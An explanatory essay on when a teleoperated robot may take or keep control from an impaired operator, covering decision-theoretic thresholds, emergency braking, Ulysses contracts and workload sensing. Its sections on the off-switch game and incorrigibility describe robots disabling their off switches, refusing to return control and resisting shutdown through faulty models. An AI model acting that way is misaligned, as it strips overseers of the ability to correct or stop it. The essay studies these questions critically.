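# When a Robot May Override an Impaired Operator: Workload, Stress and Emotion as Criteria

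## What does it mean for a machine to override an impaired operator?

Many machines that people drive or fly, such as inspection robots, cars and airliners, can also steer themselves some of the time. Some can start doing so without a command, and some can ignore commands from the person at the controls. An override is any act by which the machine's control prevails over that of its operator, the person who controls or supervises it. Robotics researchers have proposed that a machine should override its operator when the operator is impaired, meaning temporarily performing the task much worse than usual.

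An operator sits in a vehicle outside a damaged building and drives an inspection robot through it with a joystick, watching video from the robot's camera. Sensors show that the operator has a racing heart and a high workload, meaning that the task is using a large share of their limited mental capacity. The robot switches to autonomous driving. The operator pushes the joystick to take back control, but the robot keeps driving itself.

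The case is hypothetical, but operators have worked in conditions much like these. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control* (Chiou, 2017) describes the crews who sent robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001. They slept for 3 of their first 52 hours and made mistakes because of fatigue. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, plant workers with only brief training drove donated robots while wearing five pairs of gloves and a mask that narrowed their view of the screen. Suitable sensors also exist. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a live dashboard that displayed operators' blink counts, facial temperature and skin conductance.

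### Taking control, refusing to return it, and input suppression

The robot in the example took control and then blocked the operator from taking it back. A robot could do the first without the second, by driving on its own only until the operator touches the joystick. A machine can also override an operator without taking control, through input suppression, which means weakening or ignoring a particular command while the operator keeps driving. For example, if the operator steers towards a hole in the floor, the robot might not roll forward but still respond to every other command. Roboticists call this safeguarded teleoperation, and Chiou traces it to a lunar rover of the 1990s whose controller blocked unsafe commands because signals reached it late.

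Suppression comes in degrees. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car comes up from behind. Under what they call hard protection, the car ignores the steering input for a while and the driver cannot get past the block. Under soft protection the wheel only becomes stiffer, and a driver who pushes harder still changes lanes. If the car's reading of the driver and its reading of the traffic fail independently of each other, hard protection prevents an accident with probability

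P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

where P("A"|A) is the chance that the car recognises a lane change the driver is really making, and P("U"|U) the chance that it recognises a situation that is really unsafe. For soft protection, one multiplies this product by the chance that the driver gives up the manoeuvre on feeling the resistance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car makes each recognition correctly 95% of the time and that four drivers in five yield to the stiff wheel. Hard protection then prevents about 90% of the accidents and soft protection about 72%. Both kinds oppose a perfectly safe lane change equally often. The difference lies in what happens next, since the driver can push through soft protection but loses the manoeuvre under hard protection.

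Refusing to return control resembles hard protection, except that it applies to every command and lasts as long as the machine refuses. It is the hardest override to justify, partly because it removes the remedy for a mistake. If a robot wrongly takes control from a fit operator who can take it straight back, the error may waste a few seconds. A robot that refuses to return control prevents this correction just when the operator thinks something has gone wrong.

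An operator's request for control is also new evidence about their condition. A robot may have taken over because its operator seemed absent, but someone who notices the takeover and objects to it is at least awake and attending to the task, so the original reason for taking control may no longer justify keeping it. The objection does not prove competence, since a drunk driver can also grab the wheel. There are practical risks too. The survey *Who's in charge here?* (Methnani et al., 2024) lists errors, conflicts over control, frustration and eventual disuse of the system among the results of badly timed changes in a robot's autonomy.

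Drivers seem to feel a similar difference. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan summarise, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake themselves. They did not fully accept hard protection, which blocked a lane change, although it prevented accidents more effectively than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want. Drivers' acceptance of an override does not show that it is justified, and the experiments tested blocked lane changes rather than refused requests for control. Still, drivers were reluctant even though the experimenters had programmed the computer never to misjudge the traffic or the driver.

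### Impairment, error and disagreement

Impairment is a matter of performance, and a bodily sign such as a racing heart is at most evidence of it. Even an accurate heart-rate reading does not show how well the operator is driving. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026), a study of people working in physical contact with a robot, found that task performance was decoupled from the body's signs of workload.

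Incapacitation is impairment so severe that the operator cannot perform the task at all, for example after fainting. Taking control is then easy to defend, and the robot rarely has to refuse a request to give it back, because an unconscious operator cannot make one. The difficult cases involve operators who are still active and want to keep driving, and the evidence of impairment is also least clear in these cases.

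Neither a single error nor a late reaction shows that an operator is impaired. Rested and skilful operators sometimes clip a door frame, and one collision is little evidence that another is more likely than usual. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that someone who understands the situation completely and correctly may still fail to act if there is too little time.

An operator's decision may also be sound even though it conflicts with the machine's plan. The operator may have heard over the radio that a colleague is trapped behind a wall, and may be steering towards rubble that the robot's route planner treats as an obstacle. The robot could mistake this for the steering of an exhausted person. In the lane-change analysis, the corresponding mistake is to classify a safe manoeuvre as unsafe, and Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily make it rare. Designers tend to prefer false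 alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold will suit drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk. Operators can misjudge robots too. Chiou cites field research in which operators tended to override a robot whose actions did not seem to serve the goal, even when they did. A disagreement between operator and robot therefore does not show which of them is wrong.

### Who holds control, and who may change that

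Engineers use "level of autonomy" to mean how much of a task a machine does itself. The idea goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles that set out ten levels. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, suggests one or selects one, and the human decides what to do. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice early enough for the human to stop it. From level 7 upwards the human has no veto. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. A robot that refuses to return control is operating at level 7 or above while its operator asks for a lower level.

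The scale simplifies autonomy to a single quantity. Later researchers divided it into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a machine can do much of one and little of another. The inspection robot might steer around debris by itself while the operator chooses which rooms to inspect. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, a review of 42 papers, add that such scales rest on the assumption that designers will fix the level in advance. An override changes the level while the machine is running, and the ten levels alone do not determine who may make that change.

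Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished shared from traded control. In shared control the human and the computer act at the same time, as when the operator steers and the robot adjusts the speed near obstacles. In traded control they take turns. Input suppression is mostly a form of shared control, whereas taking control and refusing to return it are forms of traded control. Recent robotics research has concentrated on shared control. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) classified 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found 12 that used traded control and 3 that concerned emergency response. They searched only three publication venues for work on shared control or shared autonomy, so they will have missed some studies of traded control. Even so, there appears to be little research on situations like the damaged building.

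Under human initiative, only the operator may change the robot's level of autonomy. Chiou notes that an overloaded operator may not realise that handing over control would help, and that having to consider it adds to the load. Under mixed initiative, either the human or the machine may make the change. Jiang and Arkin (2015), whose definition Chiou adopts, call initiative mixed only if each team member has the authority to step in and seize control. By that definition, a robot that takes control and refuses to give it back ends mixed initiative, because the operator no longer has that authority. So an argument for letting robots take over when operators struggle does not by itself justify letting them refuse to give control back.

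### What sets off a takeover

A machine that is allowed to take control needs a takeover rule that sets when it may take or keep control and when it must give control back. The rule can use two kinds of trigger. A state trigger depends on the operator's condition. It might activate when measured workload has stayed high for thirty seconds, even if the robot is rolling down an empty corridor. A danger trigger activates when an accident is about to happen, such as the robot driving into a stairwell, whatever the operator's condition.

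Automatic emergency braking works on a danger trigger. In the version that Inagaki and Sheridan model, the car first determines whether the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply, then checks whether the driver is braking. It does not have to assess whether the driver is tired, upset or looking at the radio. A state trigger, which responds to the operator's condition, could act earlier, before there is any sign of an accident, but it would have to infer from outward signs how well the operator will perform. In 2004 Adams and colleagues proposed a robot that would shift control according to its operator's sensed boredom, stress, drowsiness or engagement. Chiou, reviewing the proposal, noted that it required a separate model of each user, which is hard to build, and that it included no experimental test.

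Four terms describe how well a state trigger detects impairment:

- Sensitivity is the share of impaired operators the detector catches. If it flags 90 out of 100 impaired operators, its sensitivity is 90%.
- Specificity is the share of fit operators it correctly leaves alone. If it leaves 95 out of 100 fit operators in control, its specificity is 95%.
- A false positive is a fit operator classified as impaired, such as one whose heart is racing after a run up the stairs.
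- The base rate is how common impairment is among all the occasions monitored. If operators are impaired on 2 of every 100 robot runs, the base rate is 2%.

Before anyone can work out these figures for a real takeover rule, someone has to decide what reading counts as impairment. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, come close to proposing a rule. They mainly argue that robots with adjustable autonomy can help keep people in meaningful control of machines, but they also call a transfer of control triggered by the system desirable when the human is unresponsive, under extreme stress or in a "suppressed cognitive state". They cite one earlier paper, from 1999, in support and give no measurable threshold for any of the three conditions.

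A machine could test for unresponsiveness by asking for a reply and timing how long it takes, but extreme stress suggests no such test. One of the Fukushima operators wrote of migraines, isolation and a radiation alarm that would not stop. A robot that took the words "extreme stress" literally might have taken control away from the people the plant had sent to drive it. Methnani and colleagues discuss only the transfer of control, not what the machine should do if a stressed operator then asks for it back.

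Later work has not closed the gap either. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), an experiment with 30 people on two-handed remote manipulation, criticizes existing triggers, whether based on the task or the operator's state, for lacking clear guidelines on when to intervene. A usable rule for the damaged building would have to specify how high the operator's workload or heart rate must be before the robot takes over, whose normal level to compare it with, and what the operator must do to regain control.

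## When would keeping control from the operator be justified?

A takeover rule for the damaged building has to specify how sure the robot must be that its operator is impaired before it may keep control. This threshold depends on how much damage the robot, a fit operator and an impaired operator would each probably do. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate it.

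### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the operator pushes the joystick to take back control. The robot can keep driving or let the operator drive. Let p be the probability that the operator is impaired, given the sensor data. Let M be the expected loss if the robot drives, meaning the average damage over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let H0 be the expected loss if a fit operator drives, and H1 the expected loss if an impaired operator drives.

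If the robot returns control, the expected loss is

p × H1 + (1 − p) × H0

and if it keeps control, the expected loss is M. Keeping control is the better choice when M is the smaller of the two, which is the case when

p > (M − H0) / (H1 − H0).

Suppose a fit operator's expected loss is 1 and an impaired operator's is 20, in some unit of damage to the robot and the building. If the robot drives nearly as well as a fit operator, with M = 2, the threshold is 1/19, or about 5%. If it drives much worse, with M = 10, the threshold is 9/19, or about 47%. The better robot should therefore take control from an operator who has a 20% chance of being impaired, but the worse robot should not.

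The operator's impairment matters to the decision only when the robot drives worse than a fit operator but better than an impaired one. If M were 0.5, the robot would drive better than anyone and should keep control whatever the sensors detected. If M were 25, it should return control even to an operator who was certainly impaired. As the robot improves and M approaches H0, the threshold falls towards zero, and the justification for an override comes to depend on the robot's driving rather than the operator's state.

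The severity of the impairment also matters. If the operator is only tired, with an expected loss of 4 instead of 20, the threshold for the better robot rises from 5% to 33%, and the worse robot should never keep control. A detector that reports only "impaired" therefore doesn't provide enough information to apply the rule.

The robot must also estimate M, its own expected loss, and a biased estimate shifts the threshold. Uncertainty about M does not shift it by itself, because only the average enters the formula. In the example, a robot that estimates M at 2 when the true figure is 10 will keep control at a 5% chance of impairment, when it should require 47%. The robot's estimate is most likely to be wrong when its map is out of date or dust has covered its camera, which is also when a fit operator is most likely to reach for the joystick. The operator's request for control is therefore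 evidence about the robot's driving as well as the operator's condition.

### The wrong done to a competent operator

The formula counts only damage. If a robot keeps control from a fit operator and drives through the building without a scratch, it has still taken a decision away from someone who was entitled to make it and able to make it well. One way to represent this is to add a further loss, W, whenever the robot keeps control from a fit operator. The threshold then becomes

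(M − H0 + W) / (H1 − H0 + W).

With W = 5, the threshold for the better robot rises from 5% to 25%, and the threshold for the worse robot from 47% to 58%. The change is greatest for the better robot because the original formula allowed it to override people on slight evidence. There is no obvious way to measure W, and one may doubt that a wrong to a person can be weighed against damaged equipment at all. But leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a moral judgement. (How many fit operators a given rule would catch depends on the base rate of impairment too.)

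### Asking first

A robot usually has a third option: to warn or test the operator before deciding. Software designers have long treated asking the user as a separate choice. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* uses a scheduling program called LookOut to discuss how to combine automated services with a user's direct control. In a related patent filed in 1999, Horvitz described software that estimates how likely a user is to have a certain goal, then does nothing, suggests an action for approval, or acts automatically.

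In the damaged building, consider the case where the worse robot (M = 10) has an operator with a 20% chance of being impaired. Returning control at once has an expected loss of 4.8, and keeping it has an expected loss of 10. If the robot could first test the operator with perfect accuracy, then keep control from impaired operators and return it to fit ones, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The test is therefore worth giving if it adds less than 2.0 to the expected loss, the difference between 4.8 and 2.8. A real test makes mistakes, so it would be worth less than this.

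The main drawback of a test is delay. A robot in an empty corridor can stop and wait for an answer, and may lose only a few seconds, but one sliding towards a stairwell cannot wait, and a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres every second. As the deadline nears, the harm from waiting outweighs the value of the answer, and the machine must decide whether to give the operator control without the test result.

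### Inagaki's argument from lack of time

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues from such deadlines for machine-initiated transfers of control. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) argued that cars need the authority to take over from drivers to keep them safe. This conflicts with a common principle of human-centred automation, that the human must have final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that whether the principle is correct depends on context, because people have limited capabilities and sometimes too little time to use them.

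Their main example is a distracted driver who does not brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The driver's car could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the accident with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

where P("U"|U) is again the chance that the car recognises an unsafe situation, P("NA"|NA) the chance that it recognises that the driver is taking no action, and P(IA|warning) the chance that the driver initiates an action on hearing the warning. For automatic braking, the last factor disappears. Suppose, for illustration, that the car recognises the danger 95% of the time and the missing brake pressure 99% of the time, and that 60% of drivers respond to the warning in time. Automatic braking then prevents about 94% of the accidents and the warning about 56%. If the warning comes so late that only 20% of drivers can respond, it prevents about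 19%.

The model also covers mistakes by the car. If the car fails to detect that the driver is already braking, the automatic brakes only make the stop somewhat harder than the driver expected. Inagaki and Sheridan think this will be rare, since a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the pedal. Braking when the road is safe is more serious, because another car may then hit this one from behind. A car could make this mistake less often by collecting more information before it judges the situation, but that would leave the driver less time to respond to a warning. Automatic brakes need almost no time to respond, so the more carefully a system checks for danger, the stronger the case for letting it act by itself.

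The argument is convincing for emergency braking, where the impaired or distracted driver is about to do great harm, the machine's task is simple, and there is no time to ask. It gives much less support to a robot that refuses to return control, because emergency braking responds to danger rather than to the driver's state and lasts only seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest coupling machine-initiated transfers with human-initiated ones, so that a person can take back authority when necessary. They propose this both for the blocking of lane changes, which drivers in their simulator resisted, and as a possible remedy for mistaken automatic braking.

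Others object to the idea of a machine that steps in for a failing human. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett criticised aviation for treating autonomy as an independent actor that "grabs the controls" while people passively oversee it. She called for designs that explicitly coordinate human and machine roles instead of dividing functions between them. Her proposal doesn't resolve the case of the driver who has not braked, where someone or something must act within a second. But it may affect how often such cases arise, since a person who has been passively watching may be in a poor position to take over.

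### The off-switch game

In the braking example, the driver has failed to act. When an operator actively demands control, the demand itself may contain information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple model of this situation. A robot is trying to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how much the human would value the action it has planned. It moves first and has three options:

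1. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A robot that refuses to return control chooses the first option, and an operator who reaches for the joystick is like the human who presses the switch.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the result with Stuart Russell's example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Given its information, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. If the robot books without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves a booking worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth zero. The expected value of asking is therefore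 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is better because Alice refuses exactly when the booking would be bad for her.

The same reasoning applies when the robot is confident that booking is right. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is slightly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always decides rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting for the decision, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If it is certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by waiting.

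The result changes once the human can make mistakes. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with a small probability, so that she sometimes refuses a hotel she would like or approves one she would not. For the confident robot, asking is worse than booking outright if this probability exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 31% for the less confident robot, with values from −40 to 60. How much human error a robot should tolerate before it stops deferring therefore depends heavily on how confident it is in its plan.

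Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula. They assume that the robot's beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where σ² measures how uncertain the robot is, and E[π′] how strongly the human's willingness to let the action go ahead rises with its value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and |μ| is how much the robot expects to lose if that guess was right. The robot should defer when Δ is positive. A very irrational human presses the switch almost regardless of the action's value, so E[π′] is close to zero and Δ is negative unless the robot has no preference between acting and stopping.

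"The Off-Switch Game" models human irrationality with a single number, β. A human with a low β nearly always switches the robot off when its action would be harmful, whereas one with a high β decides almost at random. If an action would cost the human 1 unit, someone with β = 0.5 switches the robot off about 88% of the time and someone with β = 5 only about 55% of the time. The paper's example of a highly irrational human is a toddler being driven to preschool by a self-driving car. The car's task is clear and the toddler would not understand a fault, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. The same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, the paper adds, because what matters is the ability to reason about the decision.

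Later analyses reached similar results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to keep its off switch when it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

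In the damaged building, then, a robot has less reason to obey an impaired operator than a fit one, as supporters of such overrides would expect. But it still has to know that the operator is impaired, and the game includes no sensors for that. The robot in the game is also uncertain about what the human wants, whereas the inspection robot and its operator probably both want to find survivors and avoid the stairwell, and are more likely to disagree about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew a human's preferences exactly could choose disastrously if it lacked a key piece of information that the human had. In the building, that information could be a radio message about a trapped colleague. The robot in the game also learns only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, gather more evidence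 and then decide for itself.

### Obedience and mistaken models

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. They measured its obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it produces compared with a robot that always obeys. This advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. They proved that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model can always do better than a blindly obedient one. In their example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

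In the long run, the advantage is greatest with the least rational humans, since their orders leave the most room for improvement. But such orders also reveal less about what the human wants, so the robot takes longer to learn. This makes the result harder to apply to impaired operators, because impairment is temporary and a robot may receive only a few orders before it has to decide whether to obey. It could learn the operator's aims beforehand, while the operator is fit, but those aims may change when the operator hears something new over the radio.

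The proof also assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the model left out some features that the human cared about. The robot then obeyed too rarely, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. When the model contained irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often and still outperformed blind obedience. An inspection robot whose model covers collisions and battery life but omits trapped colleagues has the more dangerous of these defects, and would interpret a turn towards the rubble as bad driving.

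Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a human's first order. If this is too rare, the robot treats its model as probably missing something and keeps obeying. They recommend that robots, for now, "err on the side of obedience". The safeguard would suit an operator who is fit at the start of a shift, but it would work badly with one who arrived exhausted, because the robot might take the operator's mistakes as signs of a flaw in its own model.

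Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a robot with a faulty model may resist when people most need to stop it. In one of his examples, a robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it calculate a large benefit from an action that may be very harmful. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of the total, the action causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases cannot make up for this, since no outcome is worth more than 2. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot still calculates a large benefit from continuing and treats the shutdown order only as evidence about a quantity it has misunderstood.

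The result improves if engineers program the robot to obey every shutdown order without calculating whether obeying is worthwhile. The human can then order a safe action worth 1 and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on the accuracy of the whole model. He also shows that a fixed shutdown rule can fail if the robot can avoid situations where the button works.

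The two positions are closer than *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests when it describes the disagreement as one over whether such resistance is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues agree that a faulty model makes disobedience dangerous, and Carey does not deny that a robot with a perfect model could improve on a human's orders. They differ mainly on how far designers can trust a robot to detect its own faults. Neth adds that a robot which can ignore misleading answers needs reasonable initial beliefs about what people want, and that these beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. Similarly, a robot with the wrong values for p and M in the threshold formula would apply the rule correctly and still refuse control to the wrong people.

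Carey's solution works because switching the robot off has a value of zero in his example, so a mistaken order to switch it off does little harm. An inspection robot in a corridor can usually stop safely, so there is a strong case for a stop button that its operator can always use. The same reasoning does not justify always letting the operator steer, because an impaired operator could drive the robot into the stairwell.

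### May a sober operator bind an impaired one?

A robot would seem more justified in refusing to hand over control if the operator had asked it to. Before a shift, the operator might agree that the robot should keep control if it detects signs of exhaustion, whatever the operator then demands. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

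In many everyday cases, people trust a person's earlier wish over the later one. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed a friend who asks in advance that others use all necessary force to stop him from driving home drunk. Schelling observed that any obligation we feel is usually to the sober friend who asked for help, and to whom we will have to explain ourselves the next day. He thought it equally easy to decide about someone freezing in the woods who feels drowsy and wants to be left alone.

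Schelling was less sure about the principle behind these judgements. People who think about such cases are awake, sober and free of pain, so they are not impartial between the two selves. He imagined thanking the people who had held him down for a painful operation that saved his life, and wondered what his thanks would prove. Similarly, if an operator is glad the next morning that the robot kept control, that does not show the robot was right to do so. Schelling also noted that American law did not let people bind themselves against their later wishes. For example, a guest at a weight-loss resort could not authorise the staff to stop them from leaving if they changed their mind. The law relied more on compulsory delays, which protect people from impulses that soon pass. A robot could likewise return control only if the operator repeated the request after, say, twenty seconds.

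Medical ethicists have examined the problem in more detail, because some people with recurring mental illness want doctors to treat them during a relapse even if they refuse at the time. In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor (2019) distinguish refusals by people who have become incompetent from refusals by people who are still competent. Overriding the first kind is much less controversial. The equivalent operators are roughly someone who is barely conscious and someone who is very tired but can still drive. Standing and Lawlor defend some contracts even for competent people. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so a person may pass the usual test both when signing and when refusing, but still have been more competent when signing. One could then give more weight to the earlier decision, or require a higher level of competence to cancel it.

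They also compare the intervention to stopping a man who is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know, and is competent, a "soft" paternalist lets him go. This supports a robot that keeps control briefly while it tests the operator and returns it if the operator passes, but not one that keeps control for the rest of the shift. The argument also relies on the patient having learned from past relapses what the early signs mean. An operator who has crashed several robots at the end of night shifts has similar grounds for such a contract, but a new operator who signs a standard form has much weaker grounds.

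Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes a stricter condition: an earlier decision has authority over a later one only to the extent that it better expresses values the person still holds. A drunk operator who normally cares about safety but now wants to race the robot down a corridor would meet this condition. An exhausted operator who asks for control after hearing about a trapped colleague might not, because the contract and the request may both express concern for people's safety, but only the request takes the new information into account. A robot would have to distinguish between these two operators to determine whether the contract applies.

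Consent also covers only what the operator agreed to. An operator who consents to an override "when I am impaired" has not consented to one when a run up the stairs is misclassified as exhaustion. If the operator instead accepted a specific rule, including its known rate of false positives, that would reduce W, the wrong done to a competent person, and so lower the threshold for keeping control. The reduction would be smaller if the employer had made signing a condition of the job.

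The operator's consent does not change M, H0 or H1, and other people bear part of those losses. Schelling pointed out that we have our own reasons to keep a drunk person from driving, whichever of that person's selves we think is the real one. Someone trapped in the building likewise has an interest in who drives the robot. If the operator is clearly dangerous and the robot drives well, that interest can justify an override the operator never agreed to. Consent does not make it safer for the robot to keep control if it drives worse than the tired operator.

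## Can workload be measured well enough to trigger a takeover?

To apply the threshold formula, a robot has to estimate p, the probability that its operator is impaired, from something it can sense. Workload is an obvious candidate, because an operator whose task already uses all their mental capacity has none left to handle a surprise. A robot that could measure workload might therefore take over before anything goes wrong. To do so, it would have to infer workload from its sensor readings, and then impairment from workload.

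### What the measures record

The usual reference measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they performed, each from 0 to 100, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. Filling it in during the task would interrupt the work, so people normally do it afterwards. The questionnaire can therefore help to validate a takeover rule, but it cannot trigger a takeover.

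Researchers can also give the operator a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. As the main task uses more of the operator's mental capacity, responses to the secondary task become slower and less accurate. A computer can score these responses in real time, but the extra task adds to the workload, which would be a problem for someone steering a robot past a stairwell.

Bodily measures need no extra response from the operator:

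- Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and software splits the signal into frequency bands. As a task gets harder, power in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second) tends to rise at the front of the head, and power in the alpha band (roughly 8 to 12) tends to fall further back.
- Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and estimates from the returning light how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Blood flow responds to brain activity with a delay of several seconds, so the reading lags too.
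- Pupils widen with mental effort, and a camera can track them. They also widen when the screen goes dark, for example when the robot drives into an unlit room.
- Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. It tends to fall under high workload, but physical exertion can lower it as well.

All four can run in real time, though not instantly. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, combined all of them and used two minutes of data for each estimate, during which a robot can travel a long way.

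None of these signals measures workload directly. Researchers typically record people doing an easy and a hard version of a task, then train a program to tell the recordings apart. When the program later classifies workload as high, it means that the new signal resembles the recordings from the hard version. The people in those recordings may still have been coping with the task.

### Irregular control inputs

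A robot can also estimate workload from the joystick alone, without attaching anything to the operator. *Fessonia* (Chatzithanos, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this, which assumes that overloaded operators make more errors and correct them with abrupt commands.

The program predicts each speed and turning command by extrapolating from the preceding ones, and records how far the real command differs from the prediction. It sorts these errors into nine bins, whose widths depend on how large the operator's errors are in normal driving. Every 2.5 seconds it calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the errors are spread:

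entropy = −Σ sᵢ log₉ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of errors in bin i. If every error falls in one bin, the entropy is 0, and if the errors are spread evenly over all nine, it is 1. If half fall in the central bin and a quarter in each of its neighbours, it is about 0.47. The program averages the results for speed and turning. It also narrows the bins when an operator's driving becomes steadier with practice, since otherwise a skilled operator's jerky driving would pass for normal.

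Three people tested Fessonia by driving a simulated robot around an arena. Average entropy was 0.15 when they only drove, 0.21 when the experimenters doubled the robot's top speed, 0.35 when participants counted down from 500 in threes, and 0.45 when they had to press buttons on request. The order was the same for all three. But they pressed the buttons with a mouse, so some of the irregularity in that task may have come from taking a hand off the joypad rather than from mental load.

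Fessonia averaged five successive readings, because a single difficult turn can produce a spike, and displayed a warning when the average exceeded 0.6. No participant averaged more than 0.5 even in the hardest condition, so this threshold would miss much of the sustained load the experiment created. When a warning did appear, entropy fell by about a fifth, but the experimenters had told participants to drop the button task as soon as they saw one. The fall therefore shows only that driving becomes smoother when people stop doing something else.

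Chatzithanos and colleagues acknowledge that high entropy could reflect fatigue instead of workload. This might not matter much for a takeover rule, since a tired operator may be impaired too. Mistaking skill for overload would matter more. An operator who skillfully swerves around falling debris also gives commands that are hard to predict from the previous ones.

### A closed loop, step by step

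A system that measures the operator, changes the automation and then measures the operator again is a closed loop, like a thermostat. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built one for air traffic control and tested it on 12 students who were finishing their training in Toulouse. It worked as follows:

1. Each student handled three minutes of light traffic and three minutes of heavy traffic while electrodes recorded their EEG. This calibrated the system to that person.
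2. Software cut the signal into overlapping two-second pieces, removed the effect of eye blinks, which contaminate the theta band, and discarded pieces distorted by movement or speech. It then calculated theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back.
3. A classifier selected the features that best separated light from heavy traffic for that student and gave each one a weight. During the test it calculated y(t) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(t) + b, where fᵢ(t) is the value of feature i at time t, wᵢ its weight and b a constant.
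4. The system averaged y(t) over 30 seconds and compared the result with a threshold chosen for each student. The averaging prevented the display from switching back and forth, at the cost of a slower response.
5. Above the threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, and made collision alerts more conspicuous. Below it, these aids were off.

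In the calibration data, the classifier distinguished light from heavy traffic with 75% accuracy. Each student then worked through one 15-minute scenario with the loop on and a comparable one with it off. The loop activated the aids more often in heavy traffic than in light. Students also reacted faster with the loop on (p ≈ 0.045), but their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the two scenarios.

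With 12 participants, this is modest evidence. The students had either the loop or no aid at all, so hiding irrelevant aircraft at random moments might have helped them just as much.

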